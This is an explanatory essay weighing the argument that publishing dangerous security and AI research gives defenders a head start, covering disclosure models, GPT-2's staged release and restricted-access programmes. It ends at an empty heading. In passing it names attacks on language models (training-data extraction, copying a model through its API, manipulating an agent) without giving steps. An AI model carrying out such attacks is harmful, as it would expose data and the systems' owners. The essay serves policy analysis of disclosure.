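# Publishing a dangerous result to give defenders a head start

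## What the head-start argument claims

Researchers sometimes produce a result that would help an attacker, such as a flaw in a web server, a trick for extracting private training data from a language model, or a model that writes convincing fake news. They then have to decide whom to tell, in how much detail, and when. A common argument for publishing is that capable attackers will soon find the same thing anyway, so publishing now gives defenders time to prepare. This head start is the period between defenders learning of an attack and capable attackers being able to use it.

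The argument comes from computer security, where people have disputed the disclosure of software flaws for decades. It became prominent in AI research in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the weights of its larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and nobody can run the model without them. Other teams took the opposite course. One, at the University of Washington, built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, and published the code. Its reasoning was that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, traced this reasoning to computer security and warned AI researchers against assuming that it holds in their field.

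The head-start argument depends largely on which attackers one has in mind. A capable attacker, perhaps a state agency or a strong criminal group, has the skill and resources to find the result without help. A low-capability attacker could use the result once somebody publishes it but would not have found it. The distinction is an old one. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether looking for software flaws and disclosing them reduces the cost of break-ins at all. In a mailing-list exchange with Rescorla that June, Arnold Reinhold objected that this treated attackers as a single group. He distinguished terrorists, organised criminals and hostile governments from petty criminals and people who break into systems for their own glory.

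### The premises

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Capable attackers will have the result soon, whether or not the researcher publishes it.
2. Defenders do not have it yet.
3. Defenders can protect the targets if someone tells them.
4. The harm that newly equipped attackers do in the meantime is smaller than the harm that the early warning prevents.

People who make the argument usually lead with the claim about capable attackers. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) makes it about his own attack, which copied part of a language model through the interface its owner sold to customers. He writes that someone else was "bound to be able to re-discover" it, and that they might have kept quiet and exploited it. Rediscovery did happen here, when another team independently found the same attack and published it a week after he did. This is good evidence that others could find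 the attack, though the people who did were researchers, not attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe use a broader term, counterfactual possession, for cases where an actor would have the knowledge even if nobody published it, either through rediscovery or because attackers share what they know. They would have each researcher leave a rival team's forthcoming paper out of the decision and choose the rule that the whole field should follow.

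Defenders may already know about the danger a paper reveals. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that when a technology has a single obvious misuse, defenders learn nothing new from a warning. They add that the defender is sometimes a large technology company with many AI researchers, and so is the party most likely to have had the insight already. In such a case, publication gives defenders no extra time, and nothing offsets the harm if an attacker learns from it.

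Defenders can act on what they learn much more easily in some fields than in others. For software, the usual remedy is a patch, a change to the code that removes the weakness. Programmers can often write one within weeks, and many machines install it automatically. The AI cases that Shevlane and Dafoe worry about look harder to fix. Criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by their voices, which no one can patch. Attacks on AI systems themselves fall somewhere between. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that defenders of machine-learning systems develop broader mitigations, which reduce a risk without removing its cause, instead of relying on patches.

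The premise most often left unstated is the comparison of harms. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), which shows how AI agents can re-identify people in a supposedly anonymous set of interviews, argues in its ethics statement that motivated attackers could plausibly find the method and may already be using it. It concludes that the benefits of publication outweigh the risks, without quantifying either. *Nothing Breaks* (2026), on an attack that persuades an AI agent to remove one algorithm from a list, calls its own publication "net-positive" on similar grounds. Both judgements may well be right, but they don't follow from the ease of rediscovery alone. Suppose a spy agency would have used a flaw against a dozen embassies, and publication lets ten thousand thieves use it against everyone else for a month. Publishing would then do more harm than good, even though capable attackers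 were close to finding the flaw and defenders fixed it only because they learned of it from the publication.

In Rescorla's model, a finder who keeps a software flaw secret does no harm unless an attacker also finds it. Disclosure starts an immediate wave of attacks, because attackers who didn't know about the flaw learn of it on the same day as everyone else. Disclosure is therefore worthwhile only if the expected harm from an attacker finding the flaw first exceeds the harm from the attacks that disclosure sets off. The model covers flaws for which a patch is released on the day of disclosure. Attacks could continue for longer after the publication of an AI result with no ready remedy, which would make this condition harder to meet.

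### Three times

The strength of the head-start argument depends on how soon capable attackers will arrive. If they are ten years away, silence protects everyone until then and there is little hurry to publish. If they are a week away, defenders will probably not finish in time. The argument works best somewhere in between, and three lengths of time determine whether a given case falls there.

Time to rediscovery is the time between a researcher discovering an attack and a capable attacker discovering it too. Defence time is the time from when defenders learn of the attack until most targets are safe, including the time needed to build a defence and spread it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from a centre that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, stresses that releasing a patch is often only a middle step, because the owners of the affected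 machines still have to install it.

The remaining quantity is the time until low-capability attackers can use the publication. They need an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that turns a known weakness into an attack, and it must take little skill to use. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, call the stage when such an exploit appears scripting, and they give dates for several flaws. One was in phf, a small program that came with two common web servers. Jennifer Myers posted the details on 5 February 1996, and advisories explaining the fix followed within weeks. The first known script appeared in June. Reported break-ins did not rise much until August, six months after the disclosure, and then continued until November 1998.

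The interval can be far shorter. SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* describes the React2Shell flaw, for which somebody released proof-of-concept code (code showing that an attack works). In December 2025 attackers used that code against more than 50 organisations within hours. Skilled groups copy public code as readily as unskilled ones, so the speed of the attacks is little evidence of who carried them out. The order of events probably applies to AI research better than the intervals do. An attack described in a paper becomes easier to use once somebody builds it into a tool, but if the attack requires training a large model, the wait also depends on who can pay for the computing.

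### An invented example

Suppose that on 1 March a researcher finds a flaw in widely used mail-server software and tells only the company that makes it. The company has a patch ready on 1 April, and most servers have it by 1 June, so the defence time is three months. A strong criminal group would find the same flaw on its own on 1 September, so the head start is six months, twice what defenders need. The researcher publishes the details on 1 June. Somebody turns them into an easy-to-use attack tool two months later, but few servers are still unpatched by then.

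If the group had instead found the flaw on 20 February, nine days before the researcher did, defenders would have no head start. Telling the company would still be worth doing, because it would bring forward the day the group's attacks stop working, but defenders would be catching up with an attack that was already possible.

Suppose the original dates apply again, but the researcher publishes the full method on 1 March instead of telling only the company. The criminal group reads it that day and needs a week to build an exploit.

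| | Company told first | Same, but the group already has the flaw | Full method published at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders learn of the flaw | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March |
| Most servers have the patch | 1 June | 1 June | 1 June |
| Criminal group can attack | 1 September | 20 February | 8 March |
| Easy tool available to others | 1 August | 1 August | 1 May |
| Head start | six months | none | one week |

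Defenders seemed to have time because of the September date, but publication has replaced it with 8 March. Full publication can eliminate the head start it was meant to create, because it reaches defenders and capable attackers who did not yet have the result at the same time. Defenders then have only the time those attackers need to turn the text into a working attack. Publication may also shorten defence time, for instance by pressuring the company or prompting administrators to switch off a vulnerable feature, and someone who favours publishing would want an earlier June date to reflect that. In this example, the date would have to move almost three months earlier to make up for the lost time.

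The September date also assumes that the group learns nothing from the patch, which favours telling the company first. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) list three conditions for private disclosure to work: attackers do not already know the flaw, patching is faster than rediscovery, and turning a released patch into an exploit takes long enough for most machines to update. They argue that AI agents now make all three harder to meet. In the middle column of the table, the first condition fails because the group already knows the flaw. If the group studied the patch in April, the third would fail, and the six months would shrink to a little over one.

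### What counts as publishing

The table was for a full method, but "publishing" can mean releasing much less or much more. The smallest release is a warning that some system is weak. The next is an insight, meaning the idea behind an attack without the details, and then a full method that a competent reader could follow. Larger releases include code, the weights of a trained model, or a tool that anyone can run.

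Each form of release helps different people. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that a strong insight most helps highly capable actors who could not quite have reached it alone, that code most helps less capable ones, and that weights matter to those who cannot afford the training. Their "Goldilocks zone", the range of actors able to apply a published result but not to discover it, therefore shifts with the form of release. CERT/CC cautions that even a public warning, if it comes without a remedy, can give attackers the advantage until one exists.

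Recent papers differ in how much they withhold. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), which tests AI agents partly on undisclosed flaws, gives aggregate results and withholds the targets, the exploit instructions and the patches. *Whetstones* (2026), on malware and defences that adapt to each other, releases the whole defensive side but describes only the architecture and behaviour of the malware. *Nothing Breaks* includes its attack text, on the ground that anyone could reconstruct it. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* withholds its prompts and code because the attack is so easy to carry out, though its ethics statement also cites that ease as a reason to publish. The two positions are compatible if motivated attackers would find the method unaided while many others would need the prompts and code.

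### Choosing who learns first

A researcher can also control who learns of a result. An embargo is an agreed period in which only chosen defenders know of it. Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix a weakness, then publishing after a set period or once a fix exists. In software the usual period is 90 days, and Carlini gave OpenAI that long to address an attack that extracted training data from ChatGPT. The eventual publication typically leaves out critical details, such as the proof of concept, to slow attackers down, according to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*

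This arrangement works only if there is someone to notify. CERT/CC once issued a notice that every classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's weights, can be fooled by specially crafted inputs. No vendor could fix that. The people who devised gradient descent had not deployed the vulnerable products, and nobody had a list of the companies that had.

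Managed access means giving sensitive details, code or a model only to vetted users, and it need not end on a fixed date. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, companies such as Apple, Cisco and Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations received a model that was good at finding software flaws, while the public did not. Anthropic said the purpose was to give defenders a head start. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* quotes Anthropic's reasoning that such capabilities would soon spread, while defending the world's computer infrastructure "might take years". If both estimates are right, defenders get a head start, but it is much shorter than the time they need, so early access could protect some targets and leave many others open when attackers catch up.

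## The case for publishing

People made this argument about locks long before anyone wrote software. In 1851 Alfred Hobbs, an American locksmith visiting London for the Great Exhibition, told a party of scientific men that every lock made in Britain up to then was easy to pick. On 22 July, in front of eleven witnesses, he took 25 minutes to open a six-tumbler lock by Chubb, lockmaker to Queen Victoria, on the door of a vault in Westminster. He then tried a padlock that the firm of Bramah had displayed in its Piccadilly window for many years, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Hobbs needed 51 hours, spread over 16 days, and the arbitrators awarded him the money.

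Many people worried that talking so openly about weak locks would teach dishonesty. Two years later, Hobbs and George Dodd called this worry a fallacy in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, a handbook that Dodd compiled from Hobbs's materials and Hobbs corrected. "Rogues are very keen in their profession," they wrote, and already know "much more than we can teach them". Honest owners need to know when a lock is weak, because the dishonest are "tolerably certain to be the first to apply the knowledge". Hobbs and Dodd compared the case with an earlier scare over the adulteration of London milk. Timid people had objected that exposing the tricks would teach people to use them, but the milkmen already knew the tricks and only their customers learned about them from the exposure.

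The book also contains a different argument, from Edward Cowper, a professor at King's College London. The editor, Charles Tomlinson, had asked him whether to explain the defects of English locks to the general public, and Cowper thought that exposure would push inventors to fix them. To some extent it did. Once Hobbs's method was known, Chubb added notches to its locks that blocked his instrument, though Hobbs and Dodd thought a skilled operator could still open them by other means. New locks also came onto the market, including a "patent defiance lock" whose main features other inventors had patented decades earlier.

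The evidence that rogues already knew is more mixed. For cheap locks it was probably true. At an engineers' meeting before the Exhibition, Mr Chubb produced a lock of the type used at Pentonville Prison, made to a rival's design, along with a common burglar's tool that opened it with ease. For the best locks it is much less clear, since Bramah's reward had gone unclaimed for years and even Hobbs took 51 hours. (A burglar who could open Bramah locks would admittedly have had better uses for the skill than collecting 200 guineas.)

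Price, in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, complained that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", or at least those with the right tools and dexterity. Price also pointed out that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years before, and that fortunately very few people knew. This history supports both sides of the debate over publishing. Any thief could have looked the method up, but evidently few did in those two decades and lockmakers did nothing about it.

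Even Hobbs and Dodd did not publish everything. One of the new locks had a feature to stop a dexterous thief who had occasional access to it while it was open. The inventor offered to explain the feature privately to manufacturers, and a footnote says that the thief's method is "not advisable to publish".

### Full disclosure

In software, full disclosure is the position that whoever finds a flaw should publish all the details to everyone at once. A mailing list called Full Disclosure became one of its forums, and its messages carried the line "We believe in it." Supporters argue that users who hear of a flaw immediately can protect themselves even if no patch exists, perhaps by switching off the affected feature. They also blame software vendors for the flaws, arguing that these companies cut testing short to reach the market before their competitors and will keep doing so as long as flaws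 do little harm to their business. Publicity increases that harm, which gives vendors a reason to fix the flaw and test their next product properly.

The argument about vendors is stronger than the one about what attackers know, because it can hold even if no attacker knows about the flaw yet. The mail-server example above assumed that the company had a patch ready a month after the private report. If the company ignores private reports, there is no patch on 1 April and most servers are never safe. A long head start then doesn't help, and publication may be the only way to get defenders to act.

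Some people who publish attacks also argue that disclosure hurts skilled criminals. According to *Disclosure Helps Bad Guys*, a Dark Reading column by a web security researcher, only a few people have the skill to profit from a new technique at first. "Script kiddies", attackers who rely on other people's tools, have to wait. Once the tools arrive, competition cuts the skilled attackers' earnings. The researcher concedes that the overall damage to businesses goes up at this stage. So disclosure takes money from skilled attackers partly by letting in unskilled ones, which is a benefit only if the skilled group was doing much more harm than the newcomers will.

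Telling only the defenders is harder than it sounds, and a post on a London School of Economics blog gives four reasons why. Nobody can cleanly separate good recipients from bad ones, a secret is hard to keep once anyone else has it, countermeasures take a long time to reach every affected system, and some attackers may have found the flaw already.

### When openness helps

Soldiers have a slogan that points the other way. Computer-security people say there is "no security through obscurity", meaning that a system is not safe merely because its workings are secret, while the military says that "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, presented an article on this conflict to the Full Disclosure list and told its members that both clichés are often wrong. Peter Swire is a law professor and a former White House privacy official. He sorts disclosures by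 how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, which gives four cases:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing, as between the FBI and the CIA |

The case for publishing is that a result belongs with open source, in the top right. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire's explanation for why so many computer flaws belong there is that attackers can try again. A force attacking a military base with hidden booby traps gets few attempts and risks heavy losses in each, so keeping the traps secret remains useful until the day of the attack. By contrast, someone who wants to break a mass-market program can get a copy, attack it at home as often as they like, and learn from every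 failure. The program's flaws will not stay secret for long, so publishing them helps attackers less.

Defenders also differ in how easily they can be warned and directed. An army can identify its own units and order them to change their defences, but a program's users are strangers to its maker and to each other, and nobody can command them or reach them without attackers hearing too. In Swire's view, disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when they cannot be informed without also informing attackers, and when no hierarchy exists to make them adopt the defence.

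Swire's argument about repeated attempts depends on the attacker having access. Aitel objected that anyone can run a program as many times as they need in order to attack it, and Swire answered that they can't if it runs on somebody else's machine and they lack continuous access (Aitel 2004, replying on the Full Disclosure list). Many AI systems run this way. A chatbot's users can send it message after message, but the company that runs it can watch for suspicious ones and close accounts. The company can't do this to someone who has downloaded a model's weights, so Swire's argument applies better to attacks on openly released models than to attacks on hosted ones. It has little bearing on a result like a fake-news generator, which is a weapon rather than a hidden weakness that attackers could find by probing.

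Swire also compared the open-source view's strong assumption about attackers to the strong form of the efficient-markets hypothesis, on which share prices already reflect all information, public or private. If attackers likewise know everything relevant, disclosure tells them nothing new. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, thought the view requires less than this, because attackers need only enough information to work out the rest. Swire accepted that, to the extent this is true, there is less reason for secrecy. But Shostack warned that it is hard to know how well the underground market in such information works, and that defenders who underestimate what attackers are learning will make bad decisions. Swire's model is too coarse to resolve this because it rates these quantities only as high or low.

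In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) examine the same problem for a government that holds information terrorists could use. In one of their models, the government and the terrorists both look for weak points, the government to defend them and the terrorists to attack them. Releasing information can speed up both searches. They find that release is often the better choice when the government can draw on wider society's expertise more effectively than the terrorists can use the released information. The decision therefore depends largely on whether attackers already have the knowledge and whether any defenders will act on it.

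Much of the paper explains why defenders fail to act. If terrorists blow up a chemical plant, its owner pays to repair the plant but is unlikely to pay for all the medical care and cleanup in the surrounding area. The owner therefore spends less on protection than society would want. Publicity can change this. Many substations in the American grid depend on large custom-made transformers that take months to replace, and companies kept no spares because the transformers rarely failed. The problem had existed for some time, but the industry and the Department of Homeland Security began to get serious about spares only after many articles had drawn attention to it. Publicity also affected nuclear plants. The regulator left certain weapons out of the threats that plants must be able to defeat, because the industry thought them too expensive to defend against. Critical public reports later helped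 overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards.

Shapiro and Siegel acknowledge that this pressure can fade. After a train crash in South Carolina released toxic gas and killed nine people, the city of Washington banned trains carrying deadly chemicals from passing close to the capital, but a court overturned the ban after several months of litigation. The incentive argument seems to apply to AI too, since a company whose model helps a fraudster rarely pays the victim. But publicity can only embarrass a company into adopting defences that exist, such as spare transformers, so it may not lead to a fix when nobody knows how to build one.

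Publication can bring in experts whom nobody would have thought to consult. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used performance data from a public website to study the fingerprint checks that the United States ran on arriving visitors. They found a weakness that terrorists could exploit, and a remedy, which was to take more fingerprints from certain visitors. The remedy improved the system's performance even against terrorists who knew exactly how it worked, and the government began adopting a version of it. The programme's managers had never thought of the weakness, so they had no reason to send the data to anyone with the right expertise. Telling selected defenders first works if the person selecting them knows who can help. Otherwise, publication lets people with the right expertise come forward themselves. This may be the best argument for openness about a new kind of AI attack, because it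 is often unclear what sort of expert would find the defence.

Technology Liberation Front's *Secrecy is Unsafe* (2007) quotes a magazine article in which Shapiro wrote, "Putting information behind lock and key does not make targets safe from attack."

### The milk paper

In 2005 Wein and Yifan Liu submitted a paper on a possible bioterrorist attack on the American milk supply to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Using publicly available information, they identified serious weaknesses that the dairy industry could have fixed fairly easily. They presented the work to government and industry officials months before publication. The Department of Health and Human Services nevertheless tried to block the paper, arguing that it would give potential attackers too much information. The journal published it anyway. Bruce Alberts, then president of the National Academy of Sciences,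 explained in an accompanying editorial that anyone could already find the information a terrorist might want, and that the analysis would be valuable for biodefence.

Shapiro and Siegel point out that the objection only makes sense if the department knew that the dairies had not fixed the weaknesses. They see this as a reason to publish, because publicity could force the dairies to act. But if the weaknesses were still there, publication would also have left the milk exposed until the dairies responded. Whether publishing was justified depends on whether they would have acted without the publicity.

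Alberts's first reason applies better to the facts in the paper than to the analysis. The facts were public, but Wein and Liu had used them to work out where the supply was weak, and a terrorist with the same facts would not necessarily have done the same. *Protecting Sensitive Information*, which argues for voluntary restraint by authors, includes analyses that "hypothesize creative attacks" among the unclassified material that deserves more care.

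### GPT-2 and after

Shevlane and Dafoe collected several replies by AI researchers to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, and the researchers did not all make the same argument.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, built their own version of GPT-2 and published it. They wanted to show that a malicious actor could do the same without much difficulty, which would make it futile to publish the research while withholding the model. Gokaslan also thought OpenAI's delay of several months was too long. He told Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay before publishing a software flaw is often only about a month.

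Rowan Zellers, a member of the Grover team, argued that attackers could easily build their own model and that security through obscurity does not work. A model like Grover can also help detect the text it generates, so releasing it gives defenders a tool as well as a warning. Even so, for several months at first, anyone who wanted the larger versions' weights had to email the team.

Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his team later published a language model in full, he accepted that there were dangers and argued that they were a reason for openness. As in information security, he wrote, "it is necessary for these tools to be accessible", so that researchers can expose malicious uses and guard against them. This is a stronger claim than saying that publication does no harm,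 and it needs more support, because researchers with access must produce defences that work, and there is no obvious fix for convincing fake text.

Anthropic gave the same reasoning in 2024 for publishing an attack on the safeguards of chat models. It said that others would probably discover the attack soon, if they had not already, and that wider awareness would speed up work on a fix.

A more recent version of the argument concerns tools. Hugging Face, which hosts openly released AI models, published *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) two weeks after Anthropic restricted its flaw-finding model Mythos to chosen organisations under Project Glasswing. Hugging Face argues that others can build comparable systems, perhaps from smaller and cheaper models, because much of the capability comes from the software and computing power around the model, and it expects attackers to do so. Open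 models and tools would then give defenders "access to the same class of capabilities attackers can reach for", which would otherwise belong to a few rich organisations. It adds that keeping a program's source code secret now protects it less, since AI systems are getting better at working out what a compiled program does.

Publishing a good flaw-finding tool helps defenders look for many flaws, rather than fix a single published one, including flaws in old software that its maker has abandoned. The tool also helps attackers find and use those flaws. Hugging Face responds that a large open community will detect, verify and patch flaws faster than a single vendor can. That is plausible for a project like Linux, which has its own security team, but much less so for abandoned software, where flaws may be easy to find and nobody is there to write the patch.

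### Copying an idea and having it

Gokaslan and Cohen's replication of GPT-2 is good evidence that an attacker with similar skills could have copied the model once OpenAI had described it. It is much weaker evidence that an attacker would have thought of it, because the two students knew what they were trying to build and knew from OpenAI that it worked. Shevlane and Dafoe say of AI research in general that many groups may be able to recreate a model from a paper, while very few outside the research community could have had the paper's original insight.

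The replication suggests that withholding the weights does little to stop a capable attacker once the paper is out. It does not show that publishing the paper was harmless, and a cautious person could argue that OpenAI should have withheld the description too.

A defender of publication might answer that GPT-2 was not very original, and that other teams released similar models within the year. This may be right, but Grover and Salesforce's model both came out after GPT-2, so we can't tell whether those teams would have built them without OpenAI's example. Better evidence would come from people who made the same discovery independently, and researchers have tried to measure how often that happens with software flaws.

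## The case that publication arms those who would not have found it

Critics of publishing would object even if researchers could show that capable attackers nearly always find a certain kind of result within a year, because they worry mainly about less capable attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe developed this objection for AI research in 2020. They start with what attackers and defenders would know without the publication, then consider what it adds for each side.

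Publication gives little to attackers who would have had the knowledge anyway, and where criminals trade what they know, one criminal's discovery can reach many others. How much it helps the remaining attackers depends on whether they read and understand research, and on what else they need. Some papers contain everything required to do harm, while others are useless without money, equipment and skills that no paper supplies.

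Work meant for defence can also help attackers. The Grover team built a detector for their model's fake news. When they used it to filter the model's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, at least until they trained the detector on many such articles. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to release it.

Defenders gain most when they didn't already know about the danger, when many people will work on a solution, and when an effective solution exists and is easy to spread. Master-key locks don't meet the last condition. In 2003 the computer-security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He wrote that no simple and fully effective countermeasure existed short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. A blueprint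 for a uranium centrifuge is a more extreme case, because it helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often closer to these cases than to software flaws, because it tends to exploit social habits that are hard to change. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the general benefits of open science, which could make a paper worth publishing even if it makes security worse.

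### The Goldilocks zone

The Goldilocks zone is the middle range of attacker capability, where publication helps most. The least capable attackers can't apply the result even after reading about it. Attackers who can follow the paper gain more, while the most capable gain less because they would have found the result themselves.

The shape of the curve depends on the result. In what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have produced the result. No attacker would have found it alone, so even the most capable attackers gain from publication, and the curve doesn't fall at the right-hand end. In the "script kiddie" case, the result takes almost no skill to apply, perhaps because it comes with working exploit code, so the hump extends left to include the least skilled attackers.

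One AI paper can produce several of these curves, because its insight, code and weights each help different attackers. The more computing a model takes to train, the more people benefit from ready-made weights, because fewer can afford to train their own.

Some invented numbers show why the middle of the curve can matter more than the top:

| Attackers | How many | Could use the result if published | Would have it anyway | Added by publication |
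|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agencies | 10 | 100% | 80% | 2 |
| Criminal groups | 200 | 60% | 5% | 110 |
| Amateurs | 10,000 | 1% | 0% | 100 |

In reply to the head-start argument, Shevlane and Dafoe say that researchers should consider all wrongdoers together, "rather than cherry-picking the most capable actors". Criminal groups and amateurs account for 210 of the 212 attackers that publication adds here, so someone who looked only at the state agencies would conclude that publication changes very little. If the researcher also released a tool that 30% of amateurs could use, publication would add 3,000 amateurs instead of 100.

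These figures only count attackers, though, and some attackers do more harm than others. If one state agency does as much damage as a thousand criminal groups, the agencies matter most. Eight of them would have had the attack anyway, and an early warning might protect people from all eight. Publishing helps by protecting people from attackers who would have had the result anyway, and does harm mostly by giving it to those who would not. If the result is easy to rediscover, the benefit is larger, but we can't tell much about the harm without also knowing how many people are in the middle of the curve and what they would do.

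### Defenders who already know

Shevlane and Dafoe's point that a defender may already have had the insight applies best to a company like Facebook, which spends heavily on fighting misuse of its platform. This weakens the head-start argument, which assumes the result is easy to find. If capable attackers will soon have it, a well-funded defender probably will too. Publication gives defenders a head start only when attackers would find a result that defenders would miss.

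Publication can arm attackers who would not have found the weakness themselves. But attackers may already be searching harder than defenders, particularly for a weakness that costs a platform's users money but not the platform. Many defenders, such as a small firm whose accountant gets a call in a cloned voice, also have no researchers. The objection is therefore strong when one large company can protect everybody, but much weaker when thousands of organisations have to protect themselves.

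### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Shevlane and Dafoe want each researcher to follow the rule that would suit the whole field. They therefore exclude two reasons researchers sometimes give for thinking that publishing does no harm: that another team will soon publish the same thing, and that their paper adds little to the existing literature.

Suppose three teams have the same dangerous result and all would prefer to keep it secret. If each expects another to publish, all three may publish, and the result becomes public only because they expected it to. Small contributions to a dangerous capability can also add up. One objection to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was that the model's text was too hard to direct for a disinformation campaign. Later models, including Grover, began to remove that difficulty by accepting an article's title as input. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a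 paper by the family of models and methods likely to follow from it.

The rule is harder to accept for an author who can't stop others from publishing. If she knows a rival's paper will appear in a month, her silence delays the result by a month at most. If the rival is careless, publishing a more careful version first might do some good. When Carlini published his model-copying attack, another team was a week behind him, so keeping quiet would have achieved very little.

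There is a reason for caution that applies even if nobody else follows the rule. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N people who all care about the common good, any one of whom can release something alone. Its true value is V, which may be negative. Each person estimates V with an independent random error and releases it if the estimate is positive. When V is negative, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

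P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. Take V = −1 and errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single person makes the mistake 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. Nobody in the model is selfish, and their estimates are right on average. But the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and in a larger group that estimate is more likely to be badly wrong.

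An author's decision to publish makes a large difference when everyone else with the result has chosen to stay quiet, and their silence is then evidence that she has overestimated the benefits. She may argue that someone else will publish anyway, and the model predicts that someone often will, but in those cases her own decision changes little.

Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that she assume she is the most optimistic person in the group when she estimates the value of publication. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly lower their bids, because winning would suggest that they had overestimated the prize. In one version of the model, where the true values also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each person should act only if her estimate exceeds 0.54 in a group of two, or 1 in a group of four.

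I think this is a better answer to the isolated author than appealing to a rule others may ignore, but the model is simple.

The model treats release as a yes-or-no event, but a researcher whose rival will publish in a month has to weigh a month of extra attacks against a month of extra preparation. It also assumes that researchers' errors are independent. Researchers in one field read the same papers and share many of the same enthusiasms, so others' silence may be weaker evidence than the model implies.

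Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example that closely resembles the head-start argument. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He guessed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and by Bostrom and colleagues' account this triggered the British bomb project. Rotblat told colleagues, not the public, but his decision still depended on how close a capable attacker was, and he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

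### Rescorla's calculation

Rescorla turned his condition for worthwhile disclosure into an inequality. Call the harm from attacks after disclosure public harm, and the harm that an attacker does while the flaw is still his secret, secret harm. An attacker's discovery leads to both, because the flaw eventually comes out. If p is the probability of such a discovery when the researcher stays silent, disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

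p × (secret harm + public harm) > public harm

p has to exceed 80% if the secret attacks would do a quarter as much harm as the public ones, and 50% if they would do equal harm.

To estimate p, Rescorla looked for signs that people were running out of flaws to find. The fewer flaws a program has, the more discoveries should slow down as it ages, and the more often two people should find the same one. Using records from a database run by NIST, the American standards institute, he estimated when each of 1,391 flaws had entered the software.

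The rate of discovery did not clearly decline in any of the four operating systems he examined, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. When he grouped flaws by the year they were introduced, the rate clearly declined only for those from 1999. Even a reading of the data that exaggerated the decline implied that finding half the flaws took years (he gives two and a half in some places and three and a half in another).

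Even if attackers will eventually find every flaw, silence postpones the harm, and most people would rather suffer a given harm later. Discounting future harm by 3% a year, Rescorla calculated that disclosure was justified only if discovery by an attacker would do about 12% more harm than discovery by a researcher. At a discount rate of 12%, it would have to do 52% more. He doubted that the difference was even 10%, because administrators would notice widespread secret attacks and because many machines stayed unpatched long after disclosure.

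Critics disputed the estimate of p, the probability of rediscovery. Thor Lancelot Simon wrote on a mailing list that, in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. The lack of study is a serious gap because Rescorla had inferred p from discovery rates, assuming that people find flaws in random order, and had not observed how often two people found the same flaw.

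On the Bugtraq mailing list, Benjamin Franz objected to treating flaws as comparable when one major exploit may do as much damage as thousands or even millions of smaller ones. Rescorla repeated his analysis for severe flaws alone and found that they ran out slightly more slowly, if anything. That answers part of the objection but doesn't measure the damage from a rare disaster.

Some flaws stay hidden for a long time. In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, Schneier (2026) quotes the finders as saying that three of the flaws in this widely used encryption library dated from 1998 to 2000 and went unnoticed through two decades of audits by teams including Google's. But an AI system has now found them, and attackers can use such systems too.

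In September 2026, in a post under *Entries Tagged "AI"*, Schneier predicted that the number of flaws found would keep rising, then fall as AI systems ran out of flaws to find. That fall would be the depletion Rescorla looked for but couldn't establish. It would suggest that p is much higher than he assumed, which favours disclosure. But Schneier also expects attackers to turn patches into exploits as soon as the patches appear, which would increase the public harm and count against disclosure.

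Rescorla limited his argument to routine disclosure of new examples of known kinds of flaw, and he thought research into new kinds might well be worthwhile. Many AI papers describe a new kind of attack, so his estimates are of little use for judging them, although the inequality still applies. He also noted that the calculation changes if a software maker can fix a flaw without revealing it. The company behind a hosted chatbot can sometimes do this, because its users never receive copies of the model that they could compare before and after the fix.

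### Information hazards and the horsepox dispute

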